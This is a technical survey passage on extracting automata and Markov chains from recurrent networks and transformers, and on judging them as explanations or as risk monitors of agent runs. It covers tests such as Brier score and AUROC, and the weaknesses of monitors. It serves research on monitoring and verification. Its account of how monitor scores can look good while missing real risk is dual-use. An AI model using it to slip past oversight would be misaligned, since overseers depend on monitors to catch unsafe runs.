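| Stationary entropy | $-\sum_i \pi_i \sum_j p_{ij}\log p_{ij}$, where $\pi_i$ is the long-run share of time in state $i$ |
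| Perplexity | KL divergence between the perplexities of normal and abnormal data |
| Preciseness | Mean and largest gap between a vector's label and its abstract state's label |
| Semantics entropy | $-\sum_i \theta_i\log\theta_i$ over the labels $\theta_i$ in an abstract sequence |
| Instant value trend | Smallest gap between any label in a run and the ideal value, 1 for normal runs and 0 for abnormal ones |
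| *n*-gram value trend | The same gap, added up over *n* consecutive steps |
| *n*-gram derivative trend | Difference between the strongest upward and strongest downward trend in the labels over *n* steps |
| Surprise | How much the probability that a state is good changes once the next state is known to be good |

The perplexity in this table measures how well the model separates normal data from abnormal data, not how well it predicts either.

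Preciseness is close to purity, a common clustering score that measures the share of vectors carrying the majority label of their group. Useless partitions can score high on purity. If 98% of the recorded vectors come from safe runs, putting them all in one group scores 98%, and giving each vector its own group scores 100%. The formula that Song and colleagues print for preciseness also averages signed gaps, which cancel exactly on the data that produced the averages, so an analyst should use absolute gaps.

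Sensitivity is useful to measure because if tiny disturbances often change the abstract state, many vectors lie near a boundary and the abstract trace is partly noise. But a chain with a single state has perfect sensitivity, since there is no other state to change to. Song and colleagues note that it would also score best on succinctness while containing the least information.

One score is the distance between a chain's entropy and the midpoint of the entropies of two artificial chains, one that stays where it is with probability 0.95 and one that moves uniformly at random. The original system's entropy may be far from this midpoint. For example, a faithful chain for a system that strictly alternates between two states has zero entropy and would score poorly. The coding agent's chain also has zero entropy, whatever the probabilities in its other rows, because in the long run it spends all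 its time in *done* or *unsafe*. These two states are correctly modeled as sinks because a run ends when it reaches either one.

### Comparing the futures of two histories

A finite model merges histories, so one test is whether the merged histories have the same future. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed such tests to check whether a network trained on sequences from a known deterministic finite automaton had learned the automaton's states.

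The usual test checks whether the network's next token is valid, but a model can score well on it without tracking the state of the game. In a variant of Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, players keep dropping disks until the board is full. A model that ignores the board and names a random column gives a valid move in over 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. The test can also miss differences between positions, since two positions may differ only in which moves become illegal hundreds of turns later.

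The new tests therefore use longer continuations. For two different states, let $B$ be the set of shortest continuations that are valid from the first state but not from the second. Take histories $s_1$ and $s_2$ that lead to these states, and let $L(s)$ be the continuations that the network accepts after $s$, meaning that it gives every token a probability above a threshold such as 0.01. The distinction recall is

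$$\frac{|B \cap (L(s_1)\setminus L(s_2))|}{|B|}.$$

Distinction precision is based instead on the shortest continuations that the network accepts after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$. It is the share of these that truly separate the two states. When two histories lead to the same state, the network should accept the same continuations after both. The compression score is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise.

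Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. The training routes were shortest paths, shortest paths with simulated traffic, or random walks.

| Training routes | Valid next turn | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
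| With traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A simple classifier could also read the current intersection from the networks' hidden vectors at least 91% of the time, so neither standard test revealed the problem. Forcing detours did reveal it. Replacing 1% of the turns with random valid ones cut the share of valid routes from 99% to 69% for the network trained on shortest paths. The network trained on random walks still produced 97% valid routes when half the turns were replaced, although it failed the compression test for half the states. Poor compression alone therefore doesn't reliably predict that a network will fail at a new task.

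They also gave seating puzzles to eight language models available in 2024. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but had a compression precision of only 0.21. The highest compression precision of any model was 0.53.

An analyst can test an extracted automaton the same way, by picking two histories that lead to the same state and checking whether the network treats them alike. In the log example, *read, delete* and *checks off, delete* lead to the same state, but the network flags only the second. Random sampling could still miss this difference, because only about 2% of random pairs from that state include exactly one log of the second kind.

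For Markov models, the threshold is a more serious weakness. Suppose the network gives *unsafe* a probability of 0.02 after one history and 0.9 after another. Both are above the threshold of 0.01, so the compression test treats the histories as equivalent. If the probabilities were 0.009 and 0.011, the histories would fail the test, even though the probabilities differ by only 0.002. An analyst who cares about risk should compare the probabilities themselves.

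### Looking several steps ahead

If a chain with transition matrix $T$ is right, the matrix of two-step probabilities must be $T^2$. This is a case of the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, divide a language model's reasoning into a sequence of discrete states, one per sentence, and measure the relative error

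$$\frac{\lVert T^2 - \hat T^{(2)}\rVert_F}{\lVert \hat T^{(2)}\rVert_F},$$

where $\hat T^{(2)}$ contains the two-step frequencies in the data and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In the earlier example of a program that always tries a command three times and then fails, the chain gives a 4/9 probability of still being in *retry* after two steps, but the recorded frequency is 1/3. The relative error is about 0.13, so the check exposes the bad merge.

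Harrasse and colleagues report much lower errors for models trained to reason than for a control in which they shuffled the order of the states. This comparison is hard to interpret because shuffled states are independent of each other and so already form a Markov chain. With enough data, an error computed on the shuffled sequences alone would also shrink to zero.

The two-step check can also give zero error when the model predicts no better than chance. Suppose a log contains only *ok* and *fail*, and the next label is *fail* exactly when the last two labels differ. If all four starting pairs are equally likely, knowing one label doesn't help predict either of the next two. Every entry in both matrices is then 1/2 and the error is zero, even though the last two labels together determine the next one. A three-step check would reveal the problem, because every label repeats after three steps.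 Harrasse and colleagues also run a test that compares first-order and second-order chains, which would reveal it too.

A broader check uses the first-passage time, the number of steps before a run first reaches a given state. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* compares the chain's prediction $F(d)$ for the share of runs that succeed within $d$ steps with the share $\hat F(d)$ in runs that played no part in building the chain. The largest gap,

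$$\max_d |F(d)-\hat F(d)|,$$

is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. Applied to the time until failure in the *retry* example, it is 5/9, because the chain predicts that 5/9 of runs fail within two steps and none do. But a test that finds no significant gap may simply have too little data. With 20 runs and a fixed predicted curve, the standard test at the 5% level accepts gaps of up to about 0.29.

Comparing first-passage times also pools all the runs. In the example where read-only runs end in *done* and write-access runs end in *unsafe*, the chain correctly predicts that half the runs reach *unsafe*, all at the second step. The distance between the predicted and actual distributions is therefore zero, even though the chain assigns every run a risk of one half, when the true risk is 0 for read-only runs and 1 for write-access runs.

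Calibration checks the predicted risks directly. Predictions are calibrated if, among all runs with a predicted risk of $r$, a share $r$ end badly. The access example passes this test too, since the chain predicts 0.5 for every run and half of them end badly. The Brier score is more demanding:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-y_i)^2,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if run $i$ ended badly and 0 otherwise. The chain scores 0.25, and a model that remembered the type of access would score 0. Checking calibration separately for the two types of run would also reveal the error.

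### Success at a task

Many researchers judge a finite model by how well it detects bad outputs. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

AUROC can be high even for a chain whose transitions are completely wrong. To detect false answers, Song and colleagues average the labels of the abstract states (groups of hidden vectors) that an answer passes through. This calculation doesn't use the transition probabilities, so replacing them with random numbers would leave the AUROC unchanged. A high AUROC shows that the abstract states contain information about truth, but it is not evidence that the chain can predict the model's next state.

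AUROC also ignores the size of the predicted risks. If a chain gives every bad run a risk of 0.02 and every good run 0.01, its AUROC is 1, but a monitor that stops runs at a risk of 0.5 would never stop any. If chance alone decides how each run ends, even a perfect model has an AUROC of 0.5.

When bad runs are rare, a detector with a good AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector gives only a yes-or-no flag, and it catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. Its AUROC is 0.9. If 10 runs in 1,000 are bad, it raises 108 alarms, of which nine are real.

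### Which measure to use

When a finite model is used to explain a network, its states should above all correspond to distinctions that the network makes. The best evidence comes from comparing the network's continuations after histories that the model merges and after histories that it separates. The comparison should use the probabilities of continuations as well as which ones are valid, and it should deliberately include the rare histories that the explanation is supposed to cover. This comparison is needed even when the overall agreement rate is high.

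A monitor must estimate risk accurately while a run is still under way. The Brier score and calibration on fresh runs measure this accuracy if the analyst computes them at the points where the monitor would act, and separately for important kinds of run. If the monitor only ranks runs for a human to review, AUROC is relevant, but the number of false alarms at the chosen threshold matters more.

A verified bound requires a limit on the worst error, which cannot be obtained from an average over test data. Suppose that after every possible history, the total variation distance between the system's distribution over next abstract states and the chain's is at most $\delta$. The probabilities of reaching *unsafe* within $k$ steps then differ by at most $k\delta$, because one can simulate the two together so that, if they have agreed so far, they move to different abstract states with probability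 at most $\delta$ at each step. With $\delta = 0.001$, the error over ten steps is at most 0.01. Sampling cannot show that the condition holds after every history, so the analyst must prove either this condition or that the finite model includes every behaviour of the system.

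## Experiments that extract automata from networks

An extracted automaton is easiest to judge when the correct one is known in advance. Researchers therefore choose a small formal language, train a recurrent network to tell its strings from others, and extract an automaton from the trained network. If the network has learned the language, the extracted automaton should match the smallest automaton for that language.

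An extraction can succeed by producing an automaton that matches either the language the researchers chose or the network itself. The two differ wherever the network makes mistakes. Matching the language is the goal when someone is trying to learn an unknown grammar, but anyone checking a network before relying on it needs an automaton that matches the network.

### Dividing hidden vectors into cells

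The usual test languages are the Tomita grammars, seven sets of binary strings. One contains all strings without three 0s in a row, and another all strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. None needs an automaton with more than five states. *Knowledge extraction from the learning of sequences* (2019) criticizes the use of such languages, describing them as far from real life.

In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues divide the range of each hidden unit into $q$ equal intervals, so $N$ units give $q^N$ cells. Their program starts from the network's initial vector, feeds in each symbol and records which cell the new vector falls in. Every new cell becomes a state, and the program continues from there until it finds no new cells. A standard algorithm then merges equivalent states.

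Suppose a network with two units has learned to reject strings that contain 000, and $q$ is 2. It starts at (0.1, 0.2). The first 0 moves it to (0.2, 0.9), the second to (0.8, 0.8) and the third to (0.9, 0.1), where it stays whatever it reads next. A 1 returns it to the start from any of the first three vectors. The four cells correspond to the four states of the correct automaton. But if the third 0 led to (0.9, 0.7), that vector would share a cell with (0.8, 0.8). The program explores only the first vector it finds in each cell, so the extracted automaton would accept any number of 0s.

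To test the method on a grammar they didn't know, Giles and colleagues had a program generate a random 10-state automaton and trained networks with 6 or 10 hidden units on 1,000 of its labelled strings. Three of four training runs succeeded. Different values of $q$ gave different automata, most of them large. The researchers chose the smallest and most frequent one, which had 10 states and was the same automaton the program had generated.

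The networks still misclassified a few of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, usually under 1%, while the extracted automaton made no errors. This is an excellent result for learning grammars, but it means the automaton misdescribes the networks on exactly the strings they misclassify. The selection rule makes this more likely because it favors small automata, and reproducing a network's mistakes usually takes extra states. *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) also selects the smallest automaton consistent with the training set.

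Giles and colleagues also extracted automata during training, from a network with four hidden units that was learning the language of strings that don't contain 000. The number of states rose and then fell to four for every $q$ they tried. This is some evidence against Kolen's objection that the partition creates the machine. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) reports that automata extracted by a different method also tended to shrink during training on six of the seven Tomita grammars.

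The partition can also be learned. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) trains an extra component to turn the hidden vector into discrete values. With networks of 10 hidden units, this method recovered the smallest automaton for every Tomita grammar except the sixth, the only one the original network had not learned perfectly.

Fixed grids stop working on larger networks. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) tried $q=2$ on networks with 50 or more hidden units, which gives at least $2^{50}$ cells. After 1,000 seconds the extraction was still incomplete, often with over 60,000 states, and almost no string of 1,000 symbols had a complete path through the partial automaton.

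### Using the network to answer queries

Weiss and colleagues avoid the grid by using L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a string belongs to the language. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, returns a string that the automaton misclassifies.

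Running the network on a string answers a membership query about it. Equivalence queries are harder because no general algorithm can compare a recurrent network with an automaton exactly. Weiss and colleagues therefore build a second finite model from a coarse partition of the hidden vectors and compare it with L*'s candidate automaton. If the two models conflict, the researchers run the network on the strings involved.

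If the network's output for the string contradicts the proposed automaton, the program passes the string to L* as a counterexample. Otherwise the partition is too coarse, and the program splits one cell in two with a support vector machine, a standard method for drawing a boundary between groups of points. Every counterexample therefore reveals a real error in the proposed automaton, and every state of the final automaton reflects a difference in the network's outputs. But agreement between the two finite models does not prove that either matches the network.

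### One language, step by step

Suppose a network has perfectly learned the language of strings with an even number of a's and an even number of b's. This language is a Tomita grammar with its symbols renamed, and *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) also uses it to introduce L*.

L* first queries the network on the empty string, *a* and *b*. Of these, the network accepts only the empty string. In further queries, it accepts *aa* and rejects *ab*. The first automaton L* builds has one accepting state and one rejecting state. Both symbols lead from the accepting state to the rejecting state. From the rejecting state, *a* leads back to the accepting state and *b* leaves the state unchanged.

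Suppose the current partition has three cells. The first contains the network's vectors after the empty string, *aa* and *bb*, the second contains the vector after *b*, and the third contains the vectors after *a*, *ab* and *ba*. The program explores the cells and the proposed automaton together. The string *a* leads to the third cell and the automaton's rejecting state, but *ba* leads to the same cell and the accepting state. The program then runs the network on *ba*. The network rejects the string, so the automaton is wrong and *ba* is a counterexample.

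L* assigns *a* and *b* to different states because the network accepts *aa* but rejects *ba*, so appending *a* distinguishes them. The second automaton has three states, and *ab* now shares a state with *b*, but in the partition it still shares a cell with *a*. The program runs the network on *aa* and *aba*, and both results match the automaton. This time the partition is wrong, so the program separates the vector after *a* from the one after *ab*.

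One conflict remains. The string *abb* leads to the same cell as *a*, but the automaton accepts it and the network does not. This counterexample makes L* test what happens when a *b* follows each string, which separates *b* from *ab*. The final table of answers has four different rows, one for each state:

| String | By itself | Followed by *a* | Followed by *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | accept | reject | reject |
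| *a* | reject | accept | reject |
| *b* | reject | reject | accept |
| *ab* | reject | reject | reject |

The four cells now correspond to the four states, and the search ends.

If the partition had started with only two cells, one for accepted strings and one for rejected, the program would have found no conflict and returned the wrong two-state automaton. Weiss and colleagues reduce this risk by making the first split much finer than later ones, with up to 1,024 cells in their experiments. In one of their 54 tests on random languages, the extraction still returned two states for a language that needs five.

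### Errors in networks with perfect test scores

In 36 of those 54 tests, the extracted automaton recognized exactly the language on which Weiss and colleagues had trained the network. The table gives results for several kinds of language. For the last three, the program was still finding counterexamples or refining its answer when it reached the 400-second time limit.

| Language | Symbols | States extracted | Agreement with the network | Time |
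|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven Tomita grammars | 2 | up to 5 | target grammar recovered | under 2 s |
| Random 10-state languages (100 hidden units) | 3 | 10 or 11 | 99.9% or more | 11 s |
| Letters with the digits 1 to 5 in order | 31 | 118 | 100% on training strings | 400 s |
| Lists in JSON, a data format | 8 | 441 | 100% on training strings | 400 s |
| Simple email addresses | 38 | 134 | near chance on training strings | 178 s for this automaton |

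The networks for these last three languages had scored 100% on 2,000 test strings, but the email network accepted *25.net*, which has no @ sign. The program found this error in 1.6 seconds. The JSON network accepted a list that breaks off after two commas. For the digit language, L* produced the correct automaton for the target after 9.5 seconds. A researcher who compared it only with the target would have declared success, but 85 seconds later the program found that the network also accepts *aca11*, which lacks the digits 2 to 5.

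On the email network, random testing found no counterexample in 400 seconds beyond the one supplied at the start. Weiss and colleagues also trained networks on balanced parentheses mixed with letters, a language that no finite automaton recognises. With the directed search, each new counterexample added one more level of nesting to the extracted automaton, up to eight levels. For one network, the final automaton agreed with the network on 99.98% of training strings. With random testing, extraction reached only two levels and 87% agreement. The directed search also found an unbalanced string that this network accepted, although it had classified all of its roughly 44,700 training strings correctly.

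These results support using extraction to find errors more strongly than using it to model imperfect networks. The email automaton was useless as a model, but the counterexamples found during extraction were real errors by the network. L* has no tolerance for noise, so it adds states to represent each of the network's odd decisions as if it were part of the language.

### Automata that output numbers

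*Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (Okudono, Waga and colleagues, 2020) extends the L* approach to the many networks that output a number, such as a probability or the strength of a sentiment. The table of answers now contains numbers, and a string needs a new state only if its row is not a weighted sum of existing rows. For example, if two states have the rows (0.4, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4), a string with the row (0.3, 0.3) needs no new state, because its row is half the first plus half the second. Network outputs are noisy and rarely fit such sums exactly, so the method ignores differences below a threshold.

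To answer equivalence queries, Okudono and colleagues use regression to predict the automaton's state weights from the network's hidden vector. They use the predictions to prioritize strings that lead to unexplored regions. A string is a counterexample if the outputs of the network and the automaton differ by 0.05 or more.

The researchers generated random weighted automata with outputs between 0 and 1, trained networks to imitate them, and extracted new automata from the networks. Each figure below is an average over five original automata. The baseline searches strings in order of length.

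| Symbols | Original states | Squared error ×10⁻⁴, regression | Seconds | Squared error ×10⁻⁴, baseline | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 2.39 | 338 | 2.33 | 1,390 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.46 | 5,311 | 3.55 | 5,571 |
| 10 | 20 | 3.79 | 7,799 | 3.63 | 7,473 |
| 15 | 10 | 5.52 | 10,000 | 6.17 | 8,979 |

A squared error of $4 \times 10^{-4}$ corresponds to a typical error of 0.02. Regression saved a lot of time with four symbols, but with 15 symbols and 10 states every run reached the 10,000-second limit. Regression's advantage was clearer when the training strings excluded certain patterns, because the baseline then spent time on strings unlike any in the training data. The extracted automata were often larger than the originals, averaging 38 states for 15 symbols and 20 original states. They ran about 1,300 times faster than the networks.

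The extracted automata captured only one or two levels of nesting on a version of balanced parentheses where the output depends on nesting depth. The number of levels varied with how widely the program searched.

In later work, Weiss and colleagues extracted deterministic probabilistic automata, again using a version of L*. This version matches next-symbol probabilities only to within a tolerance, so two probabilities can both match a third without matching each other. With a tolerance of 0.05, for example, 0.54 matches both 0.50 and 0.58, but 0.50 does not match 0.58. The algorithm has to divide such a series somewhere, and the set of states depends partly on where it does so.

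Spectral extraction builds a weighted automaton from a table of the network's outputs, without equivalence queries. The table, called a Hankel matrix, has a row for each prefix in one list and a column for each suffix in another, and each entry is the network's output on the prefix joined to the suffix. The number of linearly independent rows equals the number of states the automaton needs. Suppose a network gives a string of $n$ a's the probability $(1/2)^{n+1}$. The first row is 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and each later row is half the one before, so one state is enough. For a real network, the method keeps the strongest patterns in the table and discards the rest as noise.

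*Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata* (Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian, 2018) applies this approach using only queries to the network, without its training data or hidden vectors. The paper tests it on networks trained on 48 synthetic and two real datasets and reports very good approximations. The basic method can produce negative weights, and an automaton with negative weights is not a Markov chain, so probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM can't analyse it directly. The deterministic automata of Weiss and colleagues don't have this problem.

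### Approximating natural language

Extraction is harder for natural language because many transitions never appear in the data. With 50 states and a vocabulary of 20,000 words, an automaton needs a million transitions, one for each pair of state and word. A word that occurs five times in the data can supply transitions from at most five states. If missing transitions have weight zero, a single rare word can give a whole sentence the value zero. Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*, fill in missing transitions with an empirical rule and generate extra training sentences to observe more of them. They report better precision than earlier methods on two text datasets. But the filled-in transitions are guesses about the network, so a model checker that relies on them could find a path that the network would never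 follow.

Another approach fixes the automaton's structure and fits only its probabilities. Suresh and colleagues do this by minimising the KL divergence from the source. In the simplest case, where the automaton is deterministic and each transition has its own probability, the best probability for a transition is the expected number of times the source takes it, divided by the expected number of visits to the state it leaves. One can estimate both numbers by sampling text from a language model and counting. The result is the best automaton with that structure, but the structure may be poor. For example, if the states record only the previous word, the automaton cannot retain the start of a sentence, whatever its probabilities.

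Hidden Markov models (HMMs) can learn what their states should represent. GeLaTo (2023) and Ctrl-G (2024) are systems that train an HMM on text sampled from a language model and use it to control what the language model writes. Suppose a text must contain a certain keyword. At each step, the system multiplies two probabilities for every candidate token:

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \text{constraint}) \propto p_{\text{LM}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; p_{\text{HMM}}(\text{constraint} \mid x_{\le t}).$$

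Ctrl-G multiplies the language model's probability for each possible next word by the HMM's probability that the finished text will satisfy the constraint if that word is chosen. Suppose the text must contain a keyword. If the language model gives *the* a probability of 0.6 and *a* 0.4, and the HMM gives the keyword a 10% chance of appearing after *the* and 30% after *a*, the products are 0.06 and 0.12, so Ctrl-G picks *a* with probability two thirds. Ctrl-G accepts any constraint that a deterministic automaton can express, because an algorithm can track the states of the HMM and the automaton together.

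On text sampled from the language model, the HMM's log-likelihood is lower than the language model's by an average equal to the KL divergence between them. Part of this gap comes from the HMM's limited memory. An HMM can pass information from earlier text to later text only through its current hidden state, which carries at most 12 bits if there are 4,096 states. Suppose a text introduces one of 50,000 equally likely tokens and repeats it a few words later. Such an HMM can predict the repetition correctly at most 4,096/50,000 of the time, or about 8%, while a language model can copy the token.

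This gap matters less for control than for verification. A token that makes the constraint impossible to satisfy gets a probability of zero, so if the system plans for a fixed length, the finished text satisfies the constraint even when the HMM predicts badly. A poor HMM does make the text less natural. But if an analyst used the same HMM to estimate how often the language model produces forbidden text without any control, the HMM's errors would directly affect the estimate.

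### Extraction from transformers

L* can use membership queries on a transformer just as it does on a recurrent network, but the comparison with a partition has to change. A transformer's hidden vector and the next symbol are not enough to compute the next vector, so the program must keep the whole string. *Moving Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes work from 2024 that approximates the transformer's steps by an automaton with continuous states, then converts that automaton to a finite one.

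In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) propose extracting an automaton from a transformer with a single attention layer by rewriting the layer as a recurrent network and then applying spectral extraction. The layer can be rewritten this way because a recurrent network can update attention's weighted average one token at a time if it also stores the total weight.

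The construction as given has two problems. First, the weights depend on the last token of the string, so the recurrent network would need that token before it starts reading. Keeping a separate average for each possible last token fixes this, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 it makes the hidden vector 50,000 times longer. Second, the formula divides by the total weight twice. For two tokens with equal weights and values of 1, it gives 0.5 instead of 1. Leaving out the final division fixes this.

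The size of the table in the spectral step is a more serious obstacle. If the prefixes and suffixes have at most $\theta$ tokens, the number of entries grows like $T^{2\theta}$ for a vocabulary of $T$ tokens. With two symbols and $\theta = 10$, there are about 4 million entries. With 50,000 tokens and $\theta = 2$, there are about $6 \times 10^{18}$, which would take roughly 200,000 years to fill at a million queries per second. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this barrier and have not tried the method on a real transformer. They suggest sampling part of the table, which could reduce the computation if the full table has a simple structure.

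The paper's second contribution is a statistical test of whether a language model's outputs follow the same distribution as a known weighted automaton. The test would be useful for checking an extracted model, but the number of samples it needs also grows exponentially with string length. According to the theorem, the test accepts every distance below $\varepsilon$ and rejects every distance above it. No finite sample can reliably distinguish distances just below $\varepsilon$ from those just above it, so a workable version needs a gap between the acceptance and rejection thresholds.

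### Where extraction stops scaling

The size of the alphabet is the most immediate limit on L*. The algorithm fills a table that has a row for every state and every one-symbol continuation of it, and a column for every test suffix. For an automaton with 441 states, 8 symbols and 20 suffixes, the table has about 80,000 entries. With 50,000 tokens instead of 8 symbols, it would have about 441 million, and each new suffix would add another 22 million.

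More symbols also give the network more chances to make small mistakes. Weiss and colleagues trained networks with 50 LSTM units on random five-state languages. With three symbols, the extracted automata had five or six states. With five symbols, they had between 59 and 115, and all three extractions ran out of time. Networks with 500 units gave five-state automata with both alphabets, so the larger alphabet alone did not cause the extra states.

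An analyst could group the tokens into a few classes, such as nouns and verbs, but a membership query about a string of classes may then have no single answer, because the network can accept one noun-verb-noun sentence and reject another.

Another limit is that trained recurrent networks can learn non-regular languages, which no finite automaton can fully reproduce, as Blair and Pollack (1995) point out in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*. An automaton can match such a network up to a given depth, but the number of states it needs varies greatly between languages. To check nesting up to depth 8 with one type of bracket, an automaton needs 10 states, because it only has to count the open brackets. With ten types, it needs over 111 million states, because it must store the type of every open bracket in order.

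## Experiments that partition recurrent hidden states into Markov chains

A Markov chain estimated from recorded hidden vectors avoids L*'s difficulty with large alphabets because its transitions are not labelled with symbols. Researchers have built such chains for speech recognisers and digit classifiers, and related models for networks that classify film reviews. Nobody knows the correct finite model of these systems, if there is one, so the experiments mostly measure whether the extracted model helps find the network's mistakes.

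### A grid over the hidden vectors

*DeepStellar* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2019) turns a trained recurrent network into a discrete-time Markov chain. Like DeepCruiser, an earlier tool from Du and colleagues, it divides the hidden states into a grid by cutting each of $k$ principal components into $m$ intervals. It estimates the transition probabilities by counting moves between cells while the network processes its training data. With $k=3$ and $m=10$, the training data for one speech recogniser visited 595 of the 1,000 cells and made 13,643 different moves, about 4% of the possible moves between those 595 cells.

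DeepCruiser treats the input as an external choice. DeepStellar leaves the input out of the chain, so its transition probabilities depend on the speakers in the training data as well as on the network.

Du and colleagues tested DeepStellar on four networks. Two were versions of DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source speech recogniser, with hidden vectors of 4,096 and 2,048 numbers. The other two, an LSTM and a GRU with hidden vectors of 128 numbers each, classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset.

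### Detecting adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. To detect them, DeepStellar compares the traces of two inputs. If $S_x$ is the set of cells that input $x$ visits, the state similarity of $x$ and $y$ is

$$\frac{|S_x \cap S_y|}{|S_x \cup S_y|}.$$

The transition similarity is the same ratio computed for the sets of moves. With $k=3$ and $m=5$, recordings of "this book is about science" and "this book is about literature" had a state similarity of 0.71 and a transition similarity of 0.64.

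To check a recording, the tool has a text-to-speech program read the network's transcript aloud, then compares the network's trace on this synthetic speech with its trace on the original recording. If an attacker has altered a harmless recording so that the network transcribes it as "open the door", a synthetic voice saying "open the door" should produce a rather different trace. For digits, the tool compares the image with training images of the digit the network reported. A simple classifier then learns which similarity scores indicate an attack.

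The best AUROC was 0.89 for speech. For the digit LSTM, it was 0.97 against one attack method and 0.93 against two others. Du and colleagues report these AUROCs as accuracies. They are the best results from 13 grid sizes and two similarity scores, and the paper describes no separate data for choosing among these settings, so a user who had to pick one in advance should expect somewhat lower values.

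Neither similarity score uses the transition probabilities, so these results are evidence about the cells, not about the chain's predictions. State similarity also ignores the order of the cells, so two inputs that visit the same cells in a different order score 1.

### Generating tests

DeepStellar also has five measures of how thoroughly a set of test inputs exercises the network. Basic state coverage is the share of the chain's cells that the tests visit, and basic transition coverage is the share of its moves that they make. Weighted state coverage counts frequent cells more heavily. Weighted transition coverage counts probable moves more heavily, and is the only measure that uses the transition probabilities. Boundary coverage counts visits to cells just outside the region that the training data reached.

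Du and colleagues report that adversarial inputs raise coverage, and take this as a sign that the measures are sensitive to errors. On the recogniser with 595 cells, however, most of the increase came from having more varied recordings. A set of 100 ordinary recordings covered 68% of the cells and 24% of the moves. Adding 1,100 adversarial recordings raised these figures to 74% and 44%, while adding 1,100 recordings with small changes, such as noise or a different speed, raised them to 75% and 38%. For the digit networks, they added 10,000 adversarial images to 100 ordinary ones but had no control group of 10,000 ordinary images.

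The test-generation experiment is more convincing. The program starts with 100 correctly classified digits and repeatedly alters them, for example by rotating them or changing the contrast. If the network misclassifies an altered image, the program records an error. If the network classifies it correctly and the image increases coverage, the program keeps the image and alters it further. The table gives averages over five six-hour runs. DeepTest is an older tool designed to activate as many of the network's units as possible.

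| What guides the search | LSTM: moves covered | LSTM: errors found | GRU: moves covered | GRU: errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State coverage | 53% | 87,596 | 43% | 69,777 |
| Transition coverage | 96% | 41,614 | 94% | 35,228 |
| Nothing (random) | 74% | 2,219 | 72% | 19,738 |
| DeepTest | 26% | 300 | 21% | 244 |

Testing guided by state coverage found 39 times as many errors as random testing on the LSTM and 3.5 times as many on the GRU. But random testing covered more transitions on both networks, so transition coverage is a poor measure of how many errors a set of tests will find, even though using it to guide the search helps. The program also treats every altered image as still showing the original digit. If repeated changes made some images illegible, it would count the network's answers to them as errors.

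### Merging histories with similar futures

Hidden vectors in the same cell can have different futures, and DeepStellar doesn't check for this. *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, by Dong and colleagues, adds such a check. Their method groups the hidden vectors with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and writes each training text as a sequence of clusters followed by its label, such as *positive*. The AAlergia algorithm then arranges the sequences in a tree, with one node for each distinct history, and counts how often each continuation follows.

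AAlergia merges two histories into one state if they end in the same cluster and each possible continuation has a similar probability after both. The permitted difference in probability depends on how often each history occurred. Histories that end in the same cluster but have clearly different futures remain separate states.

If the clusters alone were enough to predict what follows, the final automaton would need one state per cluster, plus a start state and two states for the labels. The table compares this minimum with the number of states the method produced for three GRU networks.

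| Clusters | Minimum | Balanced parentheses | Rotten Tomatoes reviews | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 10 | 11 | 46 |
| 6 | 9 | 26 | 18 | 46 |
| 8 | 11 | 15 | 12 | 567 |
| 10 | 13 | 13 | 48 | 1,505 |

Dong and colleagues present these figures as model sizes, but they are also the closest these studies come to testing the Markov property. For the IMDB network, ten clusters became 1,505 states, so a chain with one state per cluster would have merged many histories that the algorithm separated. Some of those splits may be due to chance, because the training set contained only 3,730 reviews. For balanced parentheses, the algorithm split none of the ten clusters.

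Fidelity was measured by agreement on test inputs. One baseline also clusters the hidden vectors but keeps only the most frequent transitions, which makes the automaton deterministic.

| Data | Probabilistic automaton | Deterministic baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Tomita grammars | 94% | 64% |
| Balanced parentheses | 85% | 55% |
| Rotten Tomatoes reviews | 89% | 64% |
| IMDB reviews | 96% | 62% |

The other main baseline was the L*-based method of Weiss and colleagues. Its fidelity on the artificial languages was 3.4 percentage points higher on average, but it ran out of time on both sets of reviews, which have vocabularies of over 20,000 words.

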